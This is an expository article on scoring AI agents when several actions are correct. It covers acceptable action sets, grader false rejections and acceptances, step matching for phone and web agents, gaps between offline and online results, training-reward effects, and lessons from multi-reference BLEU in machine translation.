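# Scoring agent actions when many different actions are acceptable

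## What does it mean for several actions to be correct?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works toward a goal by taking actions such as querying a database, filling in a form or asking a question. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual rule compares what the agent did with a reference that a person recorded beforehand, which works well when only one action is correct, but often several are.

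For example, a passenger might write to an airline's customer-service agent and ask to move to an earlier flight. The agent has six possible next actions. Three are acceptable: looking up the reservation, looking up the customer, and asking which date the passenger means. The other three, cancelling the booking, issuing a refund, and ending the conversation, are mistakes. The answer key lists only one of the acceptable actions, looking up the reservation.

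The example is simplified but close to real tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives "change my flight to an earlier departure" as a typical request in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists an airline agent's tools in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The tools include both look-ups from the example, cancellation, and a way to ask the customer a question.

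### The acceptable set

The agent's state, written s, consists of the goal, the rules it works under, and everything it has done and observed so far. An action is one move available in that state. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task.

The acceptable set, A∗(s), contains every action that would be correct in state s. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to operate websites and phones, uses this notation for the actions that correctly advance the task, and points out that training data normally contain only one of them. Such a recorded action is a reference, which graders know to be acceptable and compare other actions with. If it comes from a person or expert doing the task, it is also a demonstration. It does not show whether any other action is acceptable.

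Agents built on language models choose with some randomness, so let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Its true score in that state is the probability that the chosen action lies in the acceptable set:

π(A∗(s) | s) = the sum of π(a | s) over all actions a in A∗(s)

Suppose the agent looks up the reservation 40% of the time, looks up the customer 30% of the time, asks about the date 20% of the time and cancels the booking 10% of the time. If every action except cancelling is acceptable, its true score is 0.9. If the recorded action is looking up the reservation, comparing against that action alone would give the agent 0.4.

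The set of correct actions depends on the state, so it changes as the agent learns things. Once the agent has opened the reservation and found a single flight on a single day, asking which date the passenger means may be pointless. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, built a benchmark around this idea, taking some of its states from τ²-bench's airline tasks. For each state, they compute the set using only information the agent has already seen, and they count a choice as right if it is in the set. In their simulated environments, the set contains the first actions of all the shortest plans or, if the agent has not yet seen an object it needs, the actions that would reveal unexplored places.

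Even these keys were too narrow. Li and colleagues found that between 5% and 42% of the "errors" in the simulators, depending on the system, were optimal actions. So it helps to distinguish the acceptable set, which is a fact about the situation, from the key, which is whatever the grader accepts. The acceptable set also differs from the candidate sets of partial-label learning, where exactly one member is correct and nobody knows which.

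An acceptable action need not be the best one. If an agent asks a passenger about the date when it might have been able to look it up, the passenger has to send a reply that may have been unnecessary, but the agent has not made a mistake. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a simulated market for testing business agents, makes a similar distinction by treating a permitted but commercially poor choice as a valid result for the evaluator to score.

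Someone or something has to decide whether an action belongs to the set of acceptable actions. A checker is a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether an action or a final state is acceptable. A model judge is a language model that makes the same decision, or decides which of two attempts is better. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes graders written in code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when valid answers vary. It describes model-based graders as able to handle that variety, but more expensive and less consistent, since they may give different verdicts on the same attempt.

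### Why several actions can be right

**Actions can differ in wording or arguments but have the same effect.** The agent can ask "Which date do you mean?" or "What day are you flying?" and get the same answer. Numbers can also differ only in rounding. Anthropic found that grading on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, penalised "96.12" because the key held "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the tasks and grading and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, though it is unclear how much of the gain came from rounding alone. A task can legitimately rule out such variation. If the instructions demand a particular format, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer in any other format as a true failure.

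**Steps whose order does not matter.** An agent that needs to look up both the reservation and the customer learns the same things in either order, so either look-up is an acceptable next action. This freedom mostly applies to steps that only read information. If an agent cancels the old booking before finding a seat on the earlier flight, the customer may be left without a flight. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, separated steps that change the environment from steps that do not, and found that on τ-bench's airline tasks each additional deviation in an environment-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 92%.

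**Different sequences of steps can reach the same result.** An agent that has a booking code can open the reservation directly, while one that has only a customer number can open the customer's profile, which in τ²-bench lists that person's reservations, and find the right one there. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) makes the same point about websites, where many goals have several legitimate routes. Anthropic learned in practice that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls were too rigid, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated.

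Different results can satisfy the same request. If a passenger asks for "an earlier flight" without naming a time, a seven o'clock and a nine o'clock departure may both be acceptable. Each booking leaves the airline's database in a different state, and both states are correct. Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark builders to include in the key every state that a successful agent could reach, but builders sometimes miss some. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 attempts that OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, had marked as failures, and judged that 8 had satisfied the task in valid ways that the checkers had missed.

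**A request or rule can have more than one reading.** *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to tell what the speaker wants, from vagueness, where a concept in the task has no clear definition. Either can leave a task without a single correct response. The passenger's request is ambiguous because "earlier" could mean earlier the same day or on an earlier date.

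Rules can be as unclear as requests. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that gaps or ambiguities in the policy τ²-bench gives its airline agents affected 7 of the 50 tasks. For example, one clause forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket, but another lets every passenger, including those in basic economy, change cabin. The policy leaves unclear whether the agent may upgrade the passenger first and then change the flight, since the ticket is no longer basic economy. When the benchmark's maintainers later revised the tasks, they allowed this workaround in one task and refused it in another, without changing the clause.

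The software can sometimes make up for an unclear rule. Cao also found two unclear rules in the benchmark's retail policy, but the retail tools reject a second change to an order, so no agent could act on the doubtful reading. The airline tools check much less, so the agent has to apply the rules itself.

When a policy has more than one reading, the acceptable actions conflict. A seat at seven and a seat at nine are both right at once, but making the two-step change and refusing it are each right on one reading and wrong on the other. Similarly, a human rater may find two different ratings of the same answer reasonable. Cao recommends clarifying the policy, or accepting several outcomes where it is genuinely unclear. Accepting both seems fairer to an agent that had only the text to go on, though an airline would presumably want its rule fixed.

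An answer key can also be wrong, which is a separate problem from having several correct actions. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned-up version of τ-bench's airline tasks lists only 26 of the original 50. Its curators dropped some of the others because they were ambiguous and some because they contained errors, such as wrong passenger details or a key that includes cancelling flights when the policy forbids it.

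### Steps, trajectories and final results

A grader can assess a single step, a whole trajectory, or the final result. The final result is the state of the world once the agent has stopped, not what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the final result is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The acceptable set differs at each level. Suppose the agent needs both look-ups before it changes anything, and the seven o'clock and nine o'clock flights both suit the passenger. Three actions are acceptable as an opening step. If the agent asks no questions, four trajectories are acceptable, since it can do the look-ups in either order and choose either flight. Only two final results are acceptable.

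Grading only the final result allows agents to take different routes or act in a different order, which is much of its appeal. It does not resolve cases where acceptable results differ or where a rule can be read in more than one way. The usual version is strict. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 airline cases and their scoring from τ²-bench, the database must end in exactly the state produced by replaying the recorded actions, and the agent must have told the customer every required fact. If the recorded actions put the passenger on the nine o'clock flight, an agent that chose the seven o'clock flight would fail.

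Scoring only the final state ignores the path the agent took. In *AppSci-Bench*, a model judge also assesses whether the agent followed the airline's policy, but its assessment has zero weight in the score. An agent that moves the passenger without checking whether the fare permits it can leave the database in the same state as an agent that checks. Grading the trajectory can expose the difference, but the grader then has to deal with the variety in order and route that final-state scoring avoids, and tell the good paths from the bad ones.

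Yang and colleagues assume in their analysis that every failed attempt contains at least one action outside the acceptable set, so an agent that takes only acceptable actions will succeed. This is reasonable in a controlled simulator but less reasonable at a real airline, where the last seat may sell while the agent waits for an answer. Even in a simulator, a successful attempt can include unacceptable actions. For example, an agent can book the wrong date, notice the mistake, correct it, and finish with the correct reservation.

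### False rejection and false acceptance

A grader makes a false rejection when it scores an acceptable action as wrong, and a false acceptance when it scores an unacceptable action as right. The same terms apply to trajectories and final results.

Experts reviewed 112 τ²-bench attempts for *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) and found 11 wrong verdicts, of which 8 were false rejections of correct attempts and 3 were false acceptances of incorrect ones. In one false rejection, a customer who was cancelling two reservations asked for the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent correctly answered $708, but the checker searched the reply for "1628", a total that included reservations the customer had asked to cancel. In one false acceptance, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything.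 The attempt passed because the database was unchanged and the answer key did not explicitly require a return.

An agent can score well by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that only returned empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks, and it passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o did. Some of the tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for those the checker counts an unchanged database as correct.

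Audits often measure only one of the two scoring errors, which are rejecting good attempts and accepting bad ones. Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures and classed 16 of them, or 10.7%, as false rejections. They sampled no attempts scored as successes, so they could not estimate how many bad attempts had passed.

The obvious cure for false rejections is to widen the key. In the flight example it works like this:

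| What the grader accepts | Acceptable actions rejected | Unacceptable actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the reservation | 2 | 0 |
| Either look-up | 1 | 0 |
| Either look-up, or asking about the date | 0 | 0 |
| Anything except ending the conversation | 0 | 2 |

Adding actions to a key can never create a false rejection or remove a false acceptance. The key in the third row is perfect, but only because there are six actions and someone knows which three are acceptable. Real agents write their own questions and fill in their own arguments, so a grader usually needs a general rule, and a rule loose enough to accept every good action tends to accept some bad ones.

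One compromise is to accept alternatives only for actions that change nothing. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reproduces instructions for a model judge that let an agent's information-gathering calls vary but require any call that modifies, exchanges, returns or cancels an order to match the recorded one exactly. Being strict about those calls is sensible, given what Cuadron and colleagues found about environment-changing steps. In the flight example, a judge with similar instructions would accept both look-ups and reject the cancellation. It would also reject a change to the seven o'clock flight if the recorded change was to the nine o'clock one.

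## What goes wrong when an agent is scored against one recorded action?

The clearest evidence comes from agents that operate phones and websites through the screen. Researchers have large collections of recordings of people completing tasks, where each step pairs a screenshot with the person's action, such as a tap, a swipe or typed text. In step matching, an evaluator shows the agent the goal, the steps so far and the current screenshot, asks for the next action, and compares it with the recorded one.

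*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the evaluator goes through the recording one step at a time. Whatever action the agent proposes, it next sees the screenshot the person reached. Researchers call this offline evaluation. In online evaluation, the agent acts in a working app or website, and the evaluator checks whether it completed the task.

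### How step matching works

*Android in the Wild* (2023), a dataset of recorded phone use, includes rules for matching actions. Two actions match only if they are the same type. Two taps match if they are no more than 14% of the screen apart, or if both land in the same on-screen element after the evaluator enlarges it to 240% of its original size. Two scrolls match if both are vertical or both are horizontal, so scrolling up matches scrolling down.

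Later rules are stricter in some ways and looser in others. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, require a tap to land inside the target element, typed text to match the recorded text, and a scroll to go in the recorded direction. The rule in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) allows taps to differ by 5% of the screen's width and height, and ignores what the agent types. For training, Yang and colleagues require the tap to land inside the element and the text to have a word-level F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's text.

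These tolerances absorb small variations, but they can also accept wrong actions and reject acceptable ones. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, 14% is about 150 pixels, which can easily include a neighbouring button. Yang and colleagues object to fixed distances because elements vary so much in size. Word overlap can cause both kinds of error too. "Which date do you mean?" and "What day are you flying?" share one word out of five, which gives an F1 of 0.2 and a mismatch. "Flights to London on 3 May" and "flights to London on 4 May" share five words out of six, which gives 0.83 and a match.

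Tolerances of this kind can't recognise a different valid action. A person may open an app with a direct command, while the agent scrolls through the list of installed apps to find it. The two actions have different types, so they never match. In the flight example, looking up the customer is a different action from looking up the reservation, so allowing for small inaccuracies doesn't help.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that a saved copy of a website is incomplete, so an agent can only follow the recorded route. Even if an evaluator wanted to credit another route, there would often be no saved page to show the agent next.

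Researchers often use recordings despite knowing these problems. *PersonalAlign* (2026) acknowledges that several trajectories can satisfy a user, but relies mainly on offline scores because its online tests need physical phones and someone to inspect every attempt. Many everyday apps do not run on emulators, and online results vary with the app version and the phone, while offline scores are reproducible.

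### What a match proves and what a mismatch does not

Step matching gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action in state s equals the recorded action ã(s), and 0 otherwise. Yang and colleagues call this reward partially verifiable. If the recorded action is acceptable, a reward of 1 means that the agent's action is acceptable too. But an action that gets a reward of 0 may also be acceptable, because the acceptable set A∗(s) may contain actions other than ã(s).

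Scoring against one recorded action also depends on good recordings and strict matching. Yang and colleagues found that about 20% of the steps in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone recordings, had the wrong action type or coordinates. They cut a test sample from 500 steps to 398 before using it.

They then ask when an offline score says anything about success online. Their answer uses five quantities:

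- J is the probability that the agent completes the task online.
- H is the maximum number of steps in an attempt.
- M is the offline score: the probability that the agent takes the recorded action, averaged over the recorded states.
- η is the probability that the agent takes an acceptable action other than the recorded one, averaged over the same states. This is the share that earns no credit.
- C measures the mismatch between the states the agent visits and the states in the recordings. For each state and each step, divide the probability that the agent is in that state at that step by the state's share of the recordings. C is the largest such ratio.

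The result is a lower bound on online success:

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

The proof starts with the average probability of an unacceptable action in the recorded states, which is 1 − M − η because M + η is the average probability of an acceptable one. In the states the agent visits at any given step, the probability of an unacceptable action is at most C times as large. The chance of at least one unacceptable action over H steps is therefore at most HC(1 − M − η). If every failed attempt contains an unacceptable action, the chance of failure has the same upper bound.

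The bound therefore assumes that the recorded action is always acceptable, that an agent taking only acceptable actions never fails, and that the recordings include every state the agent can reach. The last assumption is hard to meet on a phone or a website. If the agent opens even one page that isn't in the recordings, C is no longer well defined and the bound doesn't apply.

The bound is also very loose. Suppose a task runs through ten different screens, one per step, and the agent visits them in the recorded order. Each screen makes up a tenth of the recorded states, but at the first step the agent is certain to be on the first screen, so C is 10. H is also 10, so the bound is above zero only if the agent errs in fewer than 1% of recorded states. The bound also doesn't predict actual success, which can fall while the guaranteed minimum rises.

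The formula shows two ways an offline score can mislead. The first is through C, because an agent that makes a small mistake can land on an unfamiliar screen and make further mistakes that the recordings don't cover. The second is through η, which the evaluator cannot observe without knowing the acceptable set. Comparing agents by M is reasonable if η is small or about the same for every agent. If η varies, M can rise either because an agent has improved or because it has swapped one acceptable action for another.

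### A better offline score with worse behaviour

Yang and colleagues give an example with a single decision, in which any unacceptable action means failure. Put into the terms of the flight example, with the acceptable alternatives and the mistakes grouped together, it looks like this:

| | Looks up the reservation (recorded) | Takes another acceptable action | Makes a mistake | Offline score | True success |
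|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second agent | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The second agent's offline score is twice as high, but it makes mistakes half the time, five times as often as the first. Compared with the first agent, it shifts 0.6 of its probability away from acceptable alternatives, with 0.2 going to the recorded action and 0.4 to mistakes. The offline score measures only the increase on the recorded action.

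With one step and one state, H and C are both 1, and the bound gives exactly 0.9 and 0.5. So an evaluator who knew η would rank these agents correctly. But a high η doesn't in itself make an agent better, since an agent that always took the recorded action would have an η of zero and succeed every time.

### Do offline and online results diverge in practice?

Scoring agents against one recorded action can rank them differently than measuring how many tasks they complete. Yu and colleagues tested the same models both ways. On AITZ, a set of phone recordings, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B got 44.5% of steps right and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 got 41.3%. On AndroidWorld, an online benchmark of tasks in Android apps, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 27.7% of tasks and GPT-5.6 completed 54.5%. GPT-5.6 also led on AndroidControl, another set of recordings, but only by 59.8% to 55.6%.

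The same experiments tested a component that rescores candidate actions before the agent chooses one. Adding it lowered GPT-5.6's AndroidControl score from 59.8% to 58.5% but raised its AndroidWorld success from 54.5% to 61.6%. A developer who looked only at AndroidControl would have rejected the component, although the AITZ results would have supported keeping it.

Yang and colleagues' own results show a similar reversal. Their GUI-Libra-8B beat GPT-5 on the cleaned AndroidControl steps, 64.3% to 61.3%, but trailed it on AndroidWorld, 42.6% to 48.7%. GPT-5 worked with a separate model that located elements on the screen. GUI-Libra-8B had trained on phone recordings, including some from AndroidControl, so part of its offline lead may come from having learned how those people use their phones.

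None of these comparisons isolates the effect of rejecting acceptable alternatives, because the offline and online benchmarks contain different tasks and a model could be better at one kind. *UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a like-for-like test. It recorded 109 tasks, with 545 steps, in popular Chinese phone apps and kept 86 of those tasks for online runs. Offline, a task counted as a success only if every step matched the recording.

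| Agent | Steps matched | Tasks with every step matched | Tasks completed online |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

All three agents did better online than offline. Much of the difference comes from the offline rule, which fails a task if even one action differs from the recorded one, whether or not that action was a mistake. The tasks average five steps, and if each step matched independently 77.4% of the time, all five would match only 28% of the time, which is close to the 29.3% in the table.

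Zeng and colleagues instead attribute the gap to agents' ability to recover from mistakes online. An agent that taps the wrong tab, goes back and finishes the task fails offline and succeeds online. The same happens to an agent that makes no mistake but reaches the right page through the search box instead of following the recorded route. Both explanations predict higher online scores, and we can't distinguish them by judging the completed task.

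*Android in the Wild* uses an online test procedure that could show whether UItron scores higher online because acceptable alternatives count or because it can recover from mistakes. A person watches the agent and marks the attempt as failed if any action is incorrect, even if the agent might have recovered, but still counts acceptable alternatives as correct. If UItron's online scores stayed well above its offline scores under this rule, alternatives would be the likely reason, whereas recovery would be the likely reason if the gap disappeared.

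The gap between offline and online scores may also have more mundane causes. Zeng and colleagues dropped 23 tasks from the online test because of login problems and other failures. If UI-TARS-1.5-7B had failed all 23 offline, its offline score on the remaining tasks would be about 37%, almost its online score. That is an extreme case, but the dropped tasks could quite possibly explain part of the gap. GPT-4o judged the online attempts, and its errors could have moved the scores either way. The UItron models also had extra training before their online runs, but this cannot explain the gap for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which came from another team and had the largest gap of the three.

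Recovery surely accounts for some of the difference, so the 4 to 10 points in the table don't measure how often step matching rejects good work.

### What happens when the score becomes a training signal

Scoring mistakes that distort a ranking during evaluation also change the agent itself when the scores are used in training. Developers often first train a model to imitate recordings, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and a reward makes them more or less likely. If the reward comes from step matching, every acceptable alternative to the recorded action counts as a failure.

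Yang and colleagues use GRPO, a common method. For each recorded step, the model proposes eight actions. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each action's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Actions with a positive result become more likely, and those with a negative result become less likely.

Suppose two of the flight agent's eight proposals are to look up the reservation, five are to take another acceptable action, and one is to cancel the booking. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with an average of 0.25. Each reservation look-up gets about +1.7, while the five other acceptable actions get the same penalty as the cancellation, about −0.6. Repeated over thousands of steps, this pushes the model towards the demonstrator's habits, and it may lose the alternatives it would need when the usual route fails.

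*MAGA* (2026) combines phone, desktop and web agents into one model, and it still treats one recorded action as the correct answer for each of its 343,000 training examples. An 8-billion-parameter model completed 23.6% of online tasks on average before this training, 34.5% after training with GRPO on these labels, and 48.3% after learning to imitate the same data. GRPO may have done worse partly because it penalised acceptable actions that differed from the recorded one, but the experiment did not isolate a cause, and imitation also learns from one action per step.

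### Staying close to a reference model

Yang and colleagues' main remedy is to limit how far reinforcement learning can move the model from the reference policy, which is the model as it was after imitation training. They add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. Many recent training recipes leave this penalty out.

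The theoretical case is that the penalty controls both η and C. If the KL divergence in every state is at most ε, the probability of any group of actions can change by at most √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. Two further bounds follow:

η ≤ δ + √(ε/2)

C ≤ C(reference) + H · √(2ε) / ρ

Here δ is a limit on how often the reference policy departs from the recorded action, averaged over recorded states, and ρ is the fraction of recorded steps that are in the rarest state. The second bound is too loose to be of much practical use. The reinforcement learning data contain about 40,000 steps. If every step is a different state, ρ is 1/40,000, and with H = 10 and ε = 0.02 the limit on C grows by 80,000.

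The first bound makes the offline score more trustworthy by keeping acceptable alternatives rare, but it helps only if the reference policy already takes the recorded action nearly all the time. It gives no credit to an agent that has found another good way to do the task.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Without the penalty, the training reward rose just as it did with it, but performance on both AndroidControl and AndroidWorld deteriorated. The model's choices also became less varied. So in practice the penalty seems to have preserved some of the variety that matching would otherwise have removed. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the results were:

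| Strength of the penalty | AndroidControl, one try | AndroidControl, best of four tries | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 58.0% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 20.0% |

On AndroidControl, the smallest penalty gave the best results with one try. With four tries, every penalty did better than no penalty, and the largest did best. On AndroidWorld, the smallest penalty did best, raising the success rate from 21.7% to 25.2%, but Yang and colleagues ran only 115 tasks there, so the gain amounts to four tasks. A penalty of 0.01 did no better than no penalty on AndroidWorld, and 0.05 did slightly worse.

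They also checked whether the penalty made offline scores more predictive. Across versions of the models saved during training, the correlation between AndroidControl and AndroidWorld scores was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The rank correlations were 0.83 and 0.53. The theory predicts this result, but the difference could be partly chance. Judging from the reported p-values, each group had only about fourteen saved versions, and versions from the same training run are not independent.

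A control experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the general diagnosis. They trained models to tap a named element on a screen, a task with one step (H = 1) and one correct target (η = 0). Scores on two different test sets rose together, with a correlation of about 0.98 even without a penalty. Step matching predicted well when there was only one right answer and no later step.

### Shrinking unreliable penalties

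The other remedy leaves the rewards for matches alone and reduces the penalties for mismatches. Yang and colleagues multiply each negative update by a factor λ that depends on p, the share of the eight proposed actions that matched:

λ = the smaller of λ₀ + κ · p and 1

The settings λ₀ and κ differ by model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they are 0.5 and 1.5. In the flight example, where two of eight proposals match, this makes λ 0.875 and shrinks the penalty from about −0.6 to −0.5. The reasoning is that when most proposals match, the few that don't are probably mistakes and should get the full penalty, but when few match, more of the others may be acceptable.

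That inference is unreliable, because a low match rate can mean either that the agent prefers other good actions or that it doesn't know what to do. The factor is the same in both cases, and within a group it reduces the penalty for cancelling the booking as much as the penalty for looking up the customer.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, this scaling raised AndroidWorld success from 39.1% to 42.6%, again a gain of four tasks. Success on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of tasks on locally hosted websites, rose from 22.2% to 24.4%, averaged over four runs. Accuracy on AndroidControl rose from 59.8% to 62.3% when the agent had only the overall goal, but fell from 87.7% to 86.4% when it also had an instruction for each step.

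There is less evidence for the other model sizes, and in some of them the method barely changes the penalty. The 3-billion-parameter model uses λ₀ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5. With eight proposals, these settings reduce the penalty only when exactly one proposal matches, and then by less than 4%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, κ is negative, so the penalty shrinks when matches are common, which is the opposite of the original reasoning. This happens only when seven of the eight proposals match, and the reduction is again less than 4%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings.

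They also compared adaptive scaling with a fixed reduction for every mismatch. On the 3-billion-parameter model, fixed factors of 0.75 and 0.9 scored 19.1% and 20.0% on AndroidWorld, against 25.2% for adaptive scaling. But the adaptive results are identical on every benchmark to those for the KL penalty of 0.001 in the earlier comparison, so they do not show what adapting the factor adds. They do suggest that weakening every penalty is a bad idea, presumably because many mismatches really are mistakes.

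Both remedies make training more cautious about mismatches but don't identify which ones were acceptable. *LiteGUI* (2026) more directly uses a set of valid actions for each screen during training, but people have to verify those actions.

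## What did machine translation learn from using several references?

Two professional translators given the same sentence usually translate it differently, and both translations can be right. Researchers who wanted a cheap way to score translation software therefore compared its output with several human translations instead of one. They have done this for more than twenty years, so there is good evidence on how much it helps.

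### How BLEU works

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed the score that became standard in the field. For each length from one word to four, the score measures what share of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the machine's translation (the candidate) appear in at least one reference.

A cap stops a candidate from earning credit by repeating itself. An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference that contains it most often. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the candidate is the word "the" repeated seven times. One reference contains "the" twice and the other contains it once, so the cap is two and the candidate scores 2/7.

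The final score is the geometric mean of the four shares, p₁ to p₄, multiplied by a length penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

If c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference closest to it in length, the brevity penalty (BP) is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without the penalty, a very short candidate could score well by including only words likely to match a reference.

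Suppose a sentence from an airline's website has these two reference translations, which mean the same thing:

- Reference 1: morning flights are cheaper than evening flights
- Reference 2: evening flights are pricier than morning flights

One system outputs "morning flights are pricier than evening flights", which is the opposite of what the website shows. All seven words match. "Flights" occurs twice, but it also occurs twice in each reference, so the cap doesn't reduce the count. All six word pairs also match. "Are pricier" and "pricier than" come from the second reference, and "than evening" comes from the first. Four of the five runs of three words match, and one of the four runs of four words. The candidate has seven words, like both references, so BP is 1. The score is (1 · 1 · 0.8 · 0.25)^(1/4), or 0.67.

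A second system writes "morning flights cost less than evening flights", which is correct.

| Candidate | Compared with | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| …are pricier than… (wrong) | Both references | 7/7 | 6/6 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| …are pricier than… (wrong) | Reference 1 only | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| …are pricier than… (wrong) | Reference 2 only | 7/7 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.54 |
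| …cost less than… (right) | Both references | 5/7 | 3/6 | 1/5 | 0/4 | 0 |

The zeros are partly due to the texts being so short. BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero whenever any of its terms is zero. It normally adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, so a share of exactly zero is very rare. But the correct candidate also scores lower at every other length.

The length penalty (BP) never applies here. If a system had written only "morning flights", both words and the one word pair would match, but BP would be e^(1 − 7/2), or about 0.08.

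BLEU doesn't measure recall, the share of the references' words that the candidate contains, because with several references a candidate could raise its recall by using every alternative at once. Papineni and colleagues give the example of "I always invariably perpetually do", which contains more of the words in its three references than "I always do" but is a worse sentence. Similarly, an agent that could look up either the reservation or the customer doesn't need to do both.

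Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU would be wrong about many individual sentences. They expected these errors to cancel out when whole systems were compared, as long as the score was not biased toward any system and the references came from translators with different styles. In their test of three machine systems and two human translators, BLEU correlated at 0.99 with ratings by people who read only the English and at 0.96 with ratings by bilingual people. BLEU ranked the five in the same order when each news story had one randomly chosen reference instead of four. More references mainly raised the scores. For example, one human translator scored 0.26 against two references and 0.35 against four.

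### Pieces from different references

Multi-reference BLEU pools the references, so a candidate can take one phrase from one reference and the next phrase from another. BLEU doesn't check whether the phrases fit together. In the example, the false sentence scored at most 0.54 against a single reference but 0.67 against the pooled references.

The alternative is to compare the candidate with each reference separately and keep the best score. This removes the extra credit for combining pieces of different references, but the false sentence still scores higher on word overlap than the correct one, 0.54 to 0.

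Action sequences can fail in the same way. Suppose an airline agent has two valid plans for moving a passenger to an earlier flight:

- Book a new reservation, take payment, cancel the original reservation.
- Move the original reservation to the new flight, take payment, email the passenger.

If an agent moves the original reservation, takes payment and then cancels it, the passenger has no flight, even though each action and each pair of neighbouring actions occurs in a valid plan. If the agent instead books a new reservation, takes payment and emails the passenger, the passenger has two reservations.

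Pooling actions from different plans, while ignoring what the agent has already done, can lead a grader to accept a bad combination. A grader can avoid this by requiring the agent to match one plan from start to finish, or by judging each action in the state where the agent takes it. Cancelling the original reservation is acceptable after booking a new one but not after moving the original, so the acceptable set A∗(s) rules out moving the reservation and then cancelling it.

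Matching whole references misses many good combinations of their parts. An agent that followed the first plan and then emailed the passenger would match neither plan exactly.

### Writing down billions of translations

*HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) argued that overlap scores such as BLEU were sound and failed only because they had too few references. Given every correct translation, a grader could find the one closest to the candidate and count the edits needed to turn the candidate into it, which would be zero for a perfect translation.

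They tried to build such sets with a tool that starts from short phrases. For a Spanish phrase meaning "the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator first lists ways to say "prime minister", such as "PM", "premier" and "head of government". The tool stores the list as a card, which the annotator can reuse in longer phrases, such as "the [Italian] [prime minister]" and "the [prime minister] of Italy". The result is a network in which every path from start to finish is a complete translation, and a few choices at each point produce an enormous number of paths.

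Annotators built networks of possible translations for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. A single annotator's network held a median of 1.5 million translations for Arabic and 5.2 million for Chinese. Combining all the annotators' networks raised the medians to 21 billion and 26 billion.

Dreyer and Marcu also tried a second way of combining networks that allows switching between annotators mid-sentence. If one annotator wrote "the approval level was close to zero" and another wrote "the approval rate was practically zero", the combined network also accepts "the approval level was practically zero". To limit bad combinations, the method merges two sub-networks only if they translate the same part of the source sentence and share at least one wording. The second method raised the medians to 210 billion and 850 billion. It is a reasonable compromise between pooling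 everything and accepting only whole references. A similar rule could work for plans, allowing two sub-plans to be swapped only if they start from the same state and end in the same state.

Even these networks were incomplete. Dreyer and Marcu compared them with independently produced human translations, which complete networks would have contained. On average, turning a translation into the closest path in its network took edits equal to 19% of the path's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were minor, such as adding or removing an optional "the", replacing "that" with "this", or changing a variant spelling. The networks also contained some bad English, although 90% of the closest paths were grammatical according to at least one of three readers.

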